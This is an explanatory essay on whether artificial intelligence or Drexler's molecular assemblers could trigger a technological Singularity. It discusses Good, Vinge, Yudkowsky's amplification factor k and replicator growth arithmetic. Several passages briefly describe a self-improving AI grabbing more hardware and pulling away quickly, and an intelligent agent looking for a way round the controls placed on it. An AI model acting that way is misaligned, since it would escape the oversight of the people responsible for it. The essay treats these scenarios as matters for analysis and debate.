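# Nanotechnology or artificial intelligence: which discovery could trigger a technological Singularity

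## What a Singularity is and what would count as a trigger

A technological Singularity is a hypothetical transition in which technological change becomes so fast, or depends so heavily on minds more intelligent than ours, that earlier expectations about the future no longer apply. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite or undefined. Writers on the future borrowed the word in the second half of the twentieth century and have disagreed ever since about the trigger, the discovery or capability that would start the Singularity. Most name artificial intelligence (AI), specifically a machine that can improve machine intelligence. The main rival is the assembler, a molecular machine that the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s. It would build things by positioning reactive molecules, and could build more assemblers.

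The mathematician John von Neumann is the first person known to have used the word in this way, though the evidence is second-hand. In *John von Neumann*, a long memorial article published the year after von Neumann died, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and the changes it was making to human life. These seemed to the two men to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam paraphrased the conversation in a single sentence, without mentioning a particular machine, discovery or date.

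In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who made the term famous, took von Neumann to be thinking of normal progress. Vinge himself considered the creation of greater-than-human intellects the essence of the Singularity, and without them he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". By his definition, an assembler that remade the whole economy would not count as a trigger unless it also led to smarter minds. Part of the disagreement over triggers is therefore about what "Singularity" means. The wider definition at the top includes rapid change alone as well as superhuman minds, so both nanotechnology and artificial intelligence can be judged on the facts.

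### Three ideas under one name

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings of the term. One of them, the point when progress stops speeding up and begins to slow, is nearly the opposite of the usual meaning. But most serious discussion falls into three groups. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) gave them the names still used for them, and split each into a modest core claim and a strong claim.

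The accelerating change school, associated with the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological advances speed up later ones. It therefore expects more change in the next fifty years than in the last fifty, while people intuitively expect about the same amount. Its stronger claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, which a careful forecaster can use to predict when advances will occur. In 2005, Kurzweil used this approach to predict human-level AI around 2029 and the merging of people with computers around 2045, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*.

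Vinge's school is the event horizon. Human brains have produced all the technology so far, and a future that smarter minds produce would differ in kind from anything people have lived through. The strong version adds that nobody can predict such a future at all, because predicting a smarter mind's choices requires being that smart. Yudkowsky's illustration is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer: to know where it will move, you must play chess at its level. (You can still predict that it will beat you, which is one reason to doubt the strong version.)

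The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would leave human intelligence far behind. Intelligence produces technology, and once technology can raise intelligence, each improves the other. In the strong version of the claim, stated by Yudkowsky, a proponent of this view, each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, until the process reaches physical limits.

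The core claims support one another, but the strong ones conflict. Moore's law, for example, describes the long-running regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Extending it to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, contradicts the event horizon claim that no one can predict such a world. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion claim that progress would by then be far above the old curve.

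How much sense it makes to look for a trigger also depends on the school of thought. If progress follows a smooth curve, there is hardly a trigger to find, because a missing invention would cause only a small delay before another took its place. On Vinge's view, the trigger is the first mind clearly smarter than ours, however it comes about. On the explosion view, it is whatever first makes improvement self-sustaining, which may not look impressive at the time.

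People have long complained that those who discuss the Singularity talk past each other. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, found that conversations about the idea ranged too widely to test any part of it, and invited 34 people to write critical comments. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. The problem came back in July 2026, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk said much the same. Altman's Singularity, as Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, begins while people are still in charge and daily life looks normal, whereas Kurzweil's is an unmistakable break. The University of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (2026) replied with Vinge's definition, which requires machine intelligence to pass ours and improve itself too fast for anyone to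 predict or control. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, objected that none of the executives had defined the word. He tried several definitions, found that none fitted the present, and doubted that there would ever be a single moment to point to.

Both sides can be right by their own definitions, which is a good reason to ask about the mechanism rather than the label. The mechanism was less disputed. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that the industry had not yet reached full recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly helps to build stronger successors with little human guidance. People still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing centres.

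### Feedback and the factor k

A feedback loop is a process whose output goes back in as input. Compound interest is a familiar example, because the interest is added to the deposit and then earns interest itself. Whether a loop dies out or accelerates depends on how much further improvement one unit of improvement produces. That number is the amplification factor, k.

Suppose engineers make an improvement worth 1 unit, and each improvement leads to another k times as large. If k is 0.5, the improvements are worth 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and their total approaches 2 but never exceeds it. For any k below 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − k). If k is 1.1, the improvements are worth 1, 1.1, 1.21, 1.33 and so on, and the total keeps growing until something else limits it, such as a shortage of materials or a law of physics.

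| k | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 39.5 | 100 |
| 1.01 | 10.5 | 64.5 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | no limit |

In the middle rows, a process that will die out and one that will run away differ by less than a unit after ten rounds, so an observer with a short record and noisy measurements could not tell them apart. The value of k can also change. It falls if engineers use up the easy improvements first, and it may rise if a new tool makes every later step easier.

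The letter k comes from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that result from one neutron. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, introduced it with the first human-made chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in a rackets court at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. The team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite in short steps. At each step the neutron level rose and then levelled off, as a sum with k below 1 does. After one more pull, the level kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later. By then it had doubled about fourteen times, growing some 16,000-fold.

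For that pile, k was only 1.0006. The reaction rate climbed slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, from the further breakdown of the fission products, and without them the reaction would have died away. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the rate would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same fourteen doublings would have taken less than a second and a half. So k determines whether a process runs away, and the time each round takes strongly affects how fast it does.

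Yudkowsky used Fermi's pile to lay out three possible futures for AI. With k below 1, the result is a "fizzle", in which each further gain in ability takes exponentially more computing and self-improvement peters out. With k slightly above 1, AI speeds up the world economy gradually, as earlier technologies did. With k well above 1 and short rounds of improvement, a system rewrites its own software or gets hold of more hardware and pulls away quickly. Yudkowsky did not expect calculations as precise as Fermi's, because nobody understands intelligence as well as Fermi understood neutrons. He hoped people could still work out whether self-improving AI would run away, and whether it would do so slowly or explosively. He also pointed out that the comparison is limited, because uranium does not push the control rod back out, whereas an intelligent agent will look for a way round an obstacle.

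### Doubling times and bottlenecks

The doubling time is how long a growing quantity, such as the number of machines, output or some measure of ability, takes to double. If one machine copies itself once a day and every copy does the same, there will be about a billion machines after thirty days, provided the materials and energy last.

If k is 1.1, the size of the improvements doubles about every seven rounds. That takes about seven months if each round lasts a month, but about twenty-two years if each round lasts three years, which few people would call an explosion. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* applies this to AI by separating three feedback loops. AI could improve AI software, where the delay is the time it takes to train a new model. It could improve chip technology. Or it could expand chip production, which requires building new factories and has the longest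 delay.

A constant doubling time gives exponential growth, and exponential growth has no special date on it at which anything breaks. Something stranger happens if the doubling time itself shrinks. Sandberg discusses a simple equation for the growth of knowledge X,

X′(t) = g·X(t)^φ,

where X′ is the rate of growth, g is a constant and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. At exactly 1 the doubling time is constant. Above 1 the doublings come closer and closer together. With φ = 2, for example, each takes half as long as the last: ten years, then five, then two and a half. All of them together fit into twenty years, and at that date the formula gives infinity.

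Few if any writers expect infinite progress, and economists have often chosen equations that rule it out. Sandberg thinks they may be too quick to do so, because a model that predicts infinite growth can still describe growth well until some neglected limit takes over. The infinity is then a sign that the system is about to start working differently. He also complains that the name "Singularity" has misled people, who assume the idea needs a literal infinity and dismiss it for that reason.

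The neglected limit is often a bottleneck, a step that does not speed up and so limits the speed of the whole. If a project takes nine months of design and one month of laboratory tests, a machine that designs a hundred times faster cuts the total from ten months to about 1.1. Even instant design would leave the month of tests, so more intelligence would help only if it shortened the tests or made some of them unnecessary. Institutions can also slow things down. Axios noted that even a fast intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life, because companies have to reorganise their work and governments have to learn what they are dealing with.

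### The two senses of "nanotechnology"

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, the width of a few atoms. In ordinary use, "nanotechnology" covers more or less any material or device with structure between about 1 and 100 nanometres. Many examples are already on sale, including zinc oxide particles in sunscreen, carbon nanotubes that stiffen plastics, and the processor in every phone. Manufacturers make these things in bulk, without deciding where each molecule goes. Chemists mix ingredients and let random motion bring the molecules together, while chipmakers project patterns of light onto a silicon wafer and etch away what they don't want.

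The proposed trigger is molecular nanotechnology, which means building products by placing molecules exactly where a design calls for them. A machine would carry a reactive molecule to a chosen spot, bond it there and go back for the next. The difference matters for feedback as well as for precision. Sunscreen doesn't make sunscreen, and a chip factory cannot turn out another chip factory, whereas a general assembler could in principle make a second assembler. Success in the ordinary kind of nanotechnology is therefore weak evidence that the molecular kind will work. (Ordinary chips do matter to the story by another route, because AI runs on them.)

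### Four questions for any proposed trigger

1. What exactly is the discovery? "Smarter machines" is too vague. A usable answer describes something that people could recognise when it arrived, such as a program that does AI research without human help, or a device that builds a working copy of itself.

2. Which loop does it close? A new drug may save millions of lives without making the next discovery any easier. AI that improves AI feeds back into ability, while assemblers that build assemblers feed back into quantity, and a billion copies of a machine do not amount to a better design for one.

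3. What else must already exist? An assembler needs designs to build from and a supply of the right molecules. An AI needs chips and electricity, and it may need experiments that take as long as they take. Most of the bottlenecks turn up in the answers here.

4. Is one discovery enough? Vinge wrote of a "precipitating event" that might surprise even the researchers who caused it, and remarked that small things set off even the largest avalanches. An avalanche also needs a slope loaded with snow. If thousands of people spent decades loading it, the last snowball explains the timing and not much else.

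## Superhuman intelligence as the trigger: Good and Vinge

The usual case for machine intelligence as the trigger rests on one paragraph near the start of I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a long paper mostly about memory and meaning in the brain. The timeline in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) includes earlier versions of the idea, such as the computing pioneer Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and a 1959 paper by Good. But the 1965 version is the one people quote, and the philosopher David Chalmers calls it the basic argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*.

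### Good's argument, step by step

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines would design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind in an "intelligence explosion".

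Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, as long as it was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses humans at every intellectual activity, so it would by definition be better than us at design. The definition doesn't show that anyone can build such a machine, though, and Good had only a rough guess about that. The scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be a waste of money, but thought that for double the cost it could probably be ultraintelligent. He gave no calculation for the factor of two.

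Vinge also thought the gap between human-level and superhuman machines was narrow, and spoke of "only a small leap" in a 1995 Wired interview archived by Elon University. The philosopher Max More disagreed. He thought human-level machines were fairly plausible but superintelligent ones much more remote. Vinge replied in 1998 that most people he met had more trouble believing in human-level machines.

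Good's argument depends mostly on the explosion itself. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine designs a successor that is 10% better, and later machines improve on their predecessors by 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, halving each time. Every machine designs a better one, as Good required, yet none is more than about 21% better than the first. The amplification factor k is 0.5 here, and Good gave no argument that it would be above 1. He wrote only that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Even Yudkowsky, who opens his analysis with Good's paragraph, treats the returns on reinvested intelligence as an open problem.

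Jeff Hawkins, who founded a company that models computer memory on the human brain, rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion outright in *The Singularity* (2008), a special report by Glenn Zorpette, John Horgan and others for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He argued that intelligence comes largely from experience and training, and that exponential growth requires exponentially increasing amounts of matter, energy and time. The point about training applies only partly to machines. A copy starts with everything the original has learned, but engineers usually have to train a new design from scratch, so each round of improvement takes time and computing power.

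Good's comparison with "any man" leaves a smaller gap, because teams design machines. A single computer that outdid the cleverest engineer might still get less done than ten thousand engineers at a chip company. Good expected the first such computer to be very expensive. He estimated that simulating all of a person's neurons, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, might cost a hundred billion dollars. This gap disappears once copies are cheap enough to run in large numbers, so the explosion depends on the price of hardware as well as on the machine's intelligence.

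Good thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century and lead to an intelligence explosion. That did not happen, but his prediction about the machine's design was more accurate. He expected a very large artificial neural network, with many parts working in parallel, that would learn from positive and negative reinforcement much as a child does. The leading laboratories now build neural networks that learn.

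### Vinge's four routes, and then five

Vinge kept Good's runaway but widened the trigger to any mind greater than human. In 1993 he named four ways to get one:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users, as a superhuman being;
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman;
- biological improvements to the human brain.

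Vinge thought having several routes made the event more likely. In a talk at an AI conference, he still called the breadth of the research one of the strongest arguments for a Singularity (Vinge, 2010).

Having four routes to superhuman intelligence helps less if the same problem can block them all. Suppose, for illustration, that each route has a 30% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Now suppose that all four need computer hardware to keep improving, that this has a 50% chance, and that each route has a 60% chance if it happens. Each still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds drops to 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁴), or about 49%, and adding more routes with the same need could not raise it above 50%. Vinge wrote in 1993 that the three routes involving computers depended on better hardware, and he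 added in notes from 2003 that the biological route did too, indirectly.

The network that wakes up is the vaguest of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence, because he described no mechanism for it. In 2007, the roboticist Rodney Brooks asked Peter Norvig of Google whether the company had noticed any unexpected emergent properties in its enormous network, and Norvig said it had not.

Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave exact years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. He reasoned mostly from hardware. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants had accepted an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power, which gives 2002 to 2032. One minority thought the largest computers were already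 within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that they might be ten billion times too weak, in which case, Vinge wrote, there might never be a Singularity. He repeated the 2005 to 2030 range in 2003, 2008 and 2010, and as of late 2026 it has not yet passed.

In *Signs of the Singularity* (2008), written for the IEEE Spectrum report, Vinge expected some combination of five scenarios. The new one was Digital Gaia, in which tiny processors embedded in everyday objects form a network effective enough to count as a superhuman being.

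| Route | 1993 | 2008 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | yes | yes | yes |
| Networks and their users | yes | yes | yes |
| Human-computer interfaces | yes | yes | yes |
| Improved biology | yes | yes | not listed separately |
| Digital Gaia | no | yes | yes |
| Molecular nanotechnology | no | no | no |

### Making people smarter instead

Vinge called the human-centred approach intelligence amplification, meaning the use of computers to make people more capable. Ashby (1956) had earlier used a similar phrase in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, which proposed machines that would surpass the brain as engines surpass muscles. Vinge thought his approach was "very likely" a much easier road to superhuman intelligence than pure AI. Evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a mind, so engineers could add to the mind without first working out what it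 is. In the original, longer text of his essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he wrote that the internet might bring on the Singularity "before anything else".

Vinge remarked that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks in any written intelligence test. If that counts as superhuman, then superhuman intelligence had arrived by 1993 and no runaway followed. Otherwise, reaching superhuman intelligence by combining people with computers requires a much closer connection than a keyboard and a screen, which is harder to build.

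Vinge wrote that a link carrying 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients, and that the brain could probably learn to use it even if the electrodes were not precisely placed. Tapping the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but surgeons would need a detailed map of how vision works and an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes. Adding a fast new channel to the existing ones would be harder still, and he suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could grow around the device. Horgan reported in 2008 that electrodes still had to be inserted through holes in the skull, risking infection and brain damage, and that researchers did not know how the brain encodes memories. The claim that amplification is easier is therefore strongest for tools outside the head, but the gain in intelligence from those tools is also the most open to dispute.

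The human half can also be a bottleneck. If a researcher's thinking takes half the time on a project, an infinitely fast computer only doubles the speed. Vinge came close to conceding this in 2010, when he said the human side of any network was limited to a few billion people, while the machine side had "a lot more headroom". Amplified people might well make the early discoveries, but sustained runaway progress would need either better brains or machines that can continue without people.

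Part of the appeal of amplification was safety. In a talk at the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) hoped that it would let researchers keep up as events approached the runaway. His friend Mike Gannis countered that people carry the legacy of millions of years of violent evolution, which a machine designed from scratch need not inherit.

### Why nanotechnology is on neither list

Vinge knew about molecular nanotechnology, and in 1993 he credited Drexler with "spectacular insights" into how far technology could go. But his lists cover ways to create a greater-than-human mind, whereas an assembler makes objects. It could help create such a mind by making very good computers. Treder (2008), in *Vinge's Singularity*, imagined using nanofactories to build supercomputers the size of a grain of sand, then linking millions of them together. That would supply the hardware for a brute-force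 attempt at superintelligence, but Treder noted that the software was still an open question.

Vinge also saw nanotechnology as dependent on AI. In his 2007 talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, he named general assemblers among the advances that would need something like AI to be most successful.

### Is the "glut of technical riches" a cause or a definition?

Vinge's remark about a "glut of technical riches" combined a definition with a prediction. He knew that he was choosing to make superhuman minds the essence of the Singularity. In a 1998 reply to Sandberg, he agreed that people could reasonably use the word in several ways, and said he limited it to one particular form of progress and its consequences.

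Vinge predicts that people would never properly absorb the riches. In the longer text he cites Gunther Stent, whose 1969 book *The Coming of the Golden Age* foresaw an end to progress. Vinge's 1998 reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom is clearer. He agreed with Bostrom that nanotechnology without superintelligence would not lead to a singularity, because tools and design problems would become so complex that progress as a whole would level off. In his view, human design ability limits progress, and more assemblers would not raise that limit.

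Vinge's prediction could fail without a Singularity occurring by his definition. This would happen if assemblers arrived and output doubled every year for twenty years, growing about a million-fold, even though people with ordinary software did all the designing.

Vinge's argument gives some reason to expect progress to slow eventually without better minds. Someone with an assembler that can make any drug would still have to find out which drug cures a disease. But design ability can grow without a superhuman mind, through more engineers, better organisation and specialised software. Companies build airliners even though no single engineer understands every part of one. Vinge himself said in 2005 that humanity as a whole was "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". Progress might also level off only after an enormous change, so his argument gives much less reason to think that nothing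 dramatic would happen first.

In *Economics of the Singularity*, written for the same IEEE Spectrum report, Hanson defined the word more widely, in economic terms, as an "overwhelming departure" from earlier trends, more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He thought human-level machine intelligence would be enough to cause one. By that definition, a nanotechnology revolution alone would count if it sped up growth enough, no matter who designed the products. Chalmers notes that people often use "singularity" to mean the intelligence explosion, and in that sense a nanotechnology revolution would count only if it also set off such an explosion.

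### A trigger that surprises its makers

In 1993 Vinge imagined the surprised researchers protesting, "But all our previous models were catatonic! We were just tweaking some parameters". Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes his fuller description from 2008, in which a group is trying variations on its general theory when one experiment "finally gets things right" and the result transforms the world within hours. He called such a rapid change a hard takeoff. In 2005 he had estimated that a hard takeoff would take perhaps less than 100 hours, with no obvious warning signs, while a soft takeoff would take years.

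The surprise is easy to explain, because a small adjustment that moves k from 0.99 to 1.01 makes hardly any difference at first. The speed is harder to explain, because with k at 1.01 the improvements take about 70 rounds to double in size, which is well over a year if each round lasts a week. To transform the world in hours, the adjustment would have to raise k far above 1, and the rounds would have to be extremely short.

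Vinge's evidence for such speed was weak. He pointed to Slammer, a computer worm that spread across the internet in 2003, and to the rise of humans, who changed the world far faster than other animals could. Slammer shows how quickly a program can copy itself onto existing computers, but the worm didn't get better at anything. The rise of humans still took many thousands of years.

By 2010 Vinge preferred another comparison, the Cambrian explosion, when many kinds of complex animals appeared about half a billion years ago. He had begun to ask what would happen if most or all of the routes succeeded. In that case, it would make little sense to look for the one discovery that started everything. Brooks had reached a similar conclusion by 2008. He expected machines to become more intelligent gradually, generation by generation, and thought the Singularity would be a period rather than an event.

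### If no Singularity comes

In 1993 Vinge also described how he might be wrong. Hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work. The world would have very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up". This period would look like a golden age and would also be the end of progress.

Ten years later, Vinge thought he had missed the strongest argument against a Singularity, which was software. Engineers might have all the computing power they needed and still fail to organise it into a superhuman mind. Under his half-joking rule, Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware. If a thousandfold improvement in hardware brings a certain gain, the next gain of the same size requires hardware a million times better than at the start. Exponential progress in hardware would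 then produce only linear progress in software. Vinge didn't claim the rule was true, and when he first proposed it in 1998 he admitted he had no measure of how effective software is.

Vinge did suggest a way to tell which future was coming. He would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if the builders of the largest systems kept to conventional, deterministic software engineering, and on the Singularity if they turned to less predictable methods modelled on biology. Today's laboratories train their largest neural networks instead of writing out the behaviour line by line, so by Vinge's test the signs favour a Singularity. But the test concerns only how capable machines can become, and a very capable machine could still have a k below 1.

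In his 2007 talk, Vinge called the scenario in which the Singularity never happens the "Age of Failed Dreams". In it, larger and larger software projects fail. Since nobody can make use of better chips, demand falls, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law fails even though no physical barrier is in sight. Research into new materials stagnates, partly for want of better computers. Neither human-level AI nor general assemblers ever arrive. By 2040, "nerds in old-folks homes" are wandering around asking where the Singularity is.

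Vinge sketched three futures beyond that point. The world might return to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, which he considered a very plausible way for civilisation to end. It might settle into a long golden age, with a smaller population and a high standard of living for everyone. Or civilisation might fall and recover repeatedly in what he called the Wheel of Time, which he thought much more plausible than the golden age.

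## The molecular assembler as the trigger: Drexler's proposal

Vinge left nanotechnology off his lists because he was looking for ways to create minds, and an assembler makes objects. The case for treating it as a trigger comes from Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), a popular book with a foreword by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Drexler compared the coming change to "the industrial revolution, antibiotics, and nuclear weapons all rolled up in one". He expected it within ten to fifty years, or by 2036 at the latest.

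### From proteins to assemblers

Living cells contain ribosomes, molecular machines that follow instructions in a strand of RNA to link small molecules, called amino acids, into proteins. Drexler took the ribosome as proof that a machine the size of a large molecule can follow a program and build something complicated. But a ribosome makes only proteins, adding each new piece to the end of a chain. An assembler would handle many kinds of reactive molecules and attach each one wherever the design required.

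He proposed to get there in stages:

1. Genetic engineers write DNA that makes cells produce proteins of the engineers' own design. The proteins fold up and stick together into small machines, as the parts of some viruses do when biologists mix them in a test tube.
2. The protein machines make parts out of tougher stuff. One might add carbon atoms to a single spot, layer on layer, until it has grown a diamond fibre. Programmable versions make tiny solid objects of metal, ceramic or diamond.
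3. Those parts go into second-generation machines that can survive acid, vacuum, heat or cold, depending on the design, and can therefore use almost any reactive molecule that chemists use. These are the assemblers.
4. Assemblers build other products, including more assemblers.

The obvious obstacle to stage 1 was that nobody in 1986 could predict how a long protein chain would fold. Drexler (1981), the paper that launched the idea, had already suggested a way round this. Evolution does not select for proteins whose folding is easy to predict, but an engineer can choose ones that are, so designing a protein should be much easier than predicting how a natural one folds.

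The assembler in Drexler's worked example has about a million atoms and looks like a box with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long. Behind the box, a device reads instructions from a tape, a chain molecule whose bumps encode them as holes do in punched paper. Conveyors bring fuel and small groups of atoms. The arm presses each group against the unfinished product, a chemical reaction bonds it there, and the arm moves on or changes its tool. Making chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the parts is called mechanosynthesis.

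Drexler assumed that an assembler would perform a million of these operations per second. Some enzymes process molecules nearly that fast, and short arms can swing much faster than long ones, just as a mosquito can beat its wings much faster than a person can flap their arms. The assembler's arm would be about fifty million times shorter than a human arm, so a million movements a second would be as slow for its size as a person moving an arm once a minute.

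Drexler claimed, under the heading "Universal Assemblers", that assemblers would build "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist". Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that Drexler's book uses the term "universal assembler" only in that heading, and that elsewhere he says assemblers could not build some things. The trigger argument requires only a device that can make all of its own parts and a wide range of other useful things, not a universal assembler. Whether anyone can build such a device is disputed, but Drexler's next steps assume that someone can.

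### Why the arrival would be sudden

Drexler expected assemblers to spread faster than other new manufacturing methods, which usually spread slowly because engineers have to find out what each can do and then design products for it. Atoms are identical and come ready-made, and physicists already know the laws that govern how they bond. So engineers could design molecular machines on a computer and test them in simulation years before anybody could make one, a practice Drexler called design-ahead.

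The simulations would be imperfect, so engineers would leave generous margins for error and prepare alternative designs. Many systems would then work when first built. Once assemblers seemed close, companies and governments would have good reason to start designing early, because their competitors might do the same. Their designs could include better assemblers, so plans for a successor would be ready even if the first machine were crude. In Drexler's words, "Years of quiet design progress may well erupt into hardware with unprecedented suddenness".

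Designing products before the first assembler works explains why the breakthrough could be sudden, but not why rapid change would continue. Suppose engineers produce 100 good designs a year for ten years before the first assembler works. A thousand new products then appear almost at once, but after that only 100 appear each year, because people can't design them any faster.

The stockpile also carries a risk. If the simulation gets some feature of molecular bonding wrong, every design that relies on that feature will fail, including any spares that do.

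### Sixty-nine billion machines in ten hours

To copy itself, an assembler also needs a tape with the plans, machinery to process chemicals, extra arms to hold the work and probably a simple computer. Drexler called the complete system a replicator and estimated that it would have fewer than 150 million atoms, about 100 million of them in the computer, but he assumed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms per second, one arm would build a copy in 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes, which is about as long as a bacterium takes to copy itself under good conditions.

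Each copy also makes copies, so the total doubles 36 times in ten hours. That gives 2^36, or 68,719,476,736 machines, which matches Drexler's "over 68 billion". If only the original machine made copies, there would be 36 copies after the same time. The table below continues the calculation, with masses calculated as if every atom were carbon.

| Time | Doublings | Machines | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
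| 5 hours | 18 | 262,144 | 5 billionths of a gram |
| 10 hours | 36 | 69 billion | 1.4 milligrams |
| 15 hours | 54 | 18 million billion | 0.4 kilograms |
| 20 hours | 72 | 4.7 thousand billion billion | 94 tonnes |

The famous 69 billion machines would together weigh about a milligram. Almost everything happens in the second ten hours.

Drexler also said that the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two. Both claims are correct, since the machines reach a tonne after about 18 hours and the mass of the Earth after about 38. He said they would exceed the mass of the Sun and planets in "another four hours", but this would take about five, because the Sun is about 333,000 times as heavy as the Earth and reaching its mass takes a little over 18 more doublings. He wasn't predicting any of this, and added that the bottle of chemicals would have run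 dry long before.

A bottle holding one kilogram of usable molecules would last the replicators about 15.5 hours, and they would use half of it in the last 17 minutes. Freitas and Merkle reproduce a later popular account of a similar design, in which the replicators sit in a special chemical bath and stop when they have used it up.

Heat becomes a more serious problem as the replicators multiply. Freitas and Merkle estimate that replication needs a theoretical minimum of about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules for each carbon atom placed, or about 56 million joules per kilogram. To grow from half a tonne to a tonne in 1,000 seconds, the replicators would need 28 megawatts, which as waste heat would boil away more than ten tonnes of water in that time. Ten doublings later, they would need about 29 gigawatts.

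Copying errors would also slow growth. Drexler noted that the DNA-copying machinery in some cells makes less than one mistake in 100 billion operations. If a replicator were that accurate and placed one atom per operation, about one copy in a hundred would contain a misplaced atom. At one mistake in 100 million, the average copy would have ten misplaced atoms, and hardly any copies would be perfect. Some of these errors would do no harm, but if half of all copies failed to work, ten hours would produce about 2.2 million machines instead of 69 billion. Growth would still be exponential, and would stop only if the average machine broke before making one working copy, which corresponds to an amplification factor k below 1.

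So the ten-hour figure is a fair calculation of growth in a well-stocked, well-cooled vat. Beyond the vat, growth would depend on how quickly the chemical plants and power supply could expand, and those would double every 17 minutes only if assemblers could build them that fast.

A self-replicating system doesn't have to be molecular. Drexler described a "clanking" replicator, a network of automated factories, mines and power stations that together could build more of the same. In the 1980s the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc already had a plant that made 250 machines a month, including 100 robots, with nobody on the machining floor at night. But such a system has to make a vast range of parts, above all computer chips, which is difficult. Molecular replication is easier because the smallest parts are atoms. Drexler was sure that assemblers would arrive before industry became fully automatic.

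### An engineer's year every ten seconds

Copying only produces more machines of the same kind. To get better ones, Drexler relied on automated engineering, in which software designs and tests new devices with little or no human help. Assemblers would build extremely fast computers to run that software. Drexler thought engineers could make whole computers smaller and a million times faster than a synapse, the gap across which brain cells send chemical signals to one another.

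In the book's chapter on thinking machines, Drexler imagined an AI built this way. It would think a million times faster than a human brain, draw 15 megawatts, and do a year of an engineer's work every ten seconds.

Drexler's arithmetic is sound if the engineer works about seven and a half hours every day of the year. Ten seconds multiplied by a million is ten million seconds, or about 2,780 hours. The machine would complete an ordinary working year of 2,000 hours in 7.2 seconds. In an hour it would complete 360 of Drexler's engineer-years, each using about 42 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs around four dollars at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

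The power figure is quite conservative. A human brain runs on about 15 to 20 watts, and a million times 15 watts is 15 megawatts, so the machine does no more thinking per joule than a brain. But cooling it would be difficult. Drexler later calculated that a cubic centimetre of molecular machinery could shed about 100,000 watts, so the machine would need at least 150 cubic centimetres, roughly the volume of a teacup.

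The calculation addresses only speed and assumes that someone has already written software that can do an engineer's job. If a good engineer could not solve a problem in a century, the fast machine would also fail, after 17 minutes. Many copies working together, or a better way of thinking, might solve it.

The usual objection is that experiments are a bottleneck, because they take time however fast the designer thinks. Drexler began his answer by distinguishing science from engineering. Scientists have to find out how nature works, whereas engineers can stay within known laws, use simulation and leave a margin where the simulation is uncertain, so they can skip some experiments.

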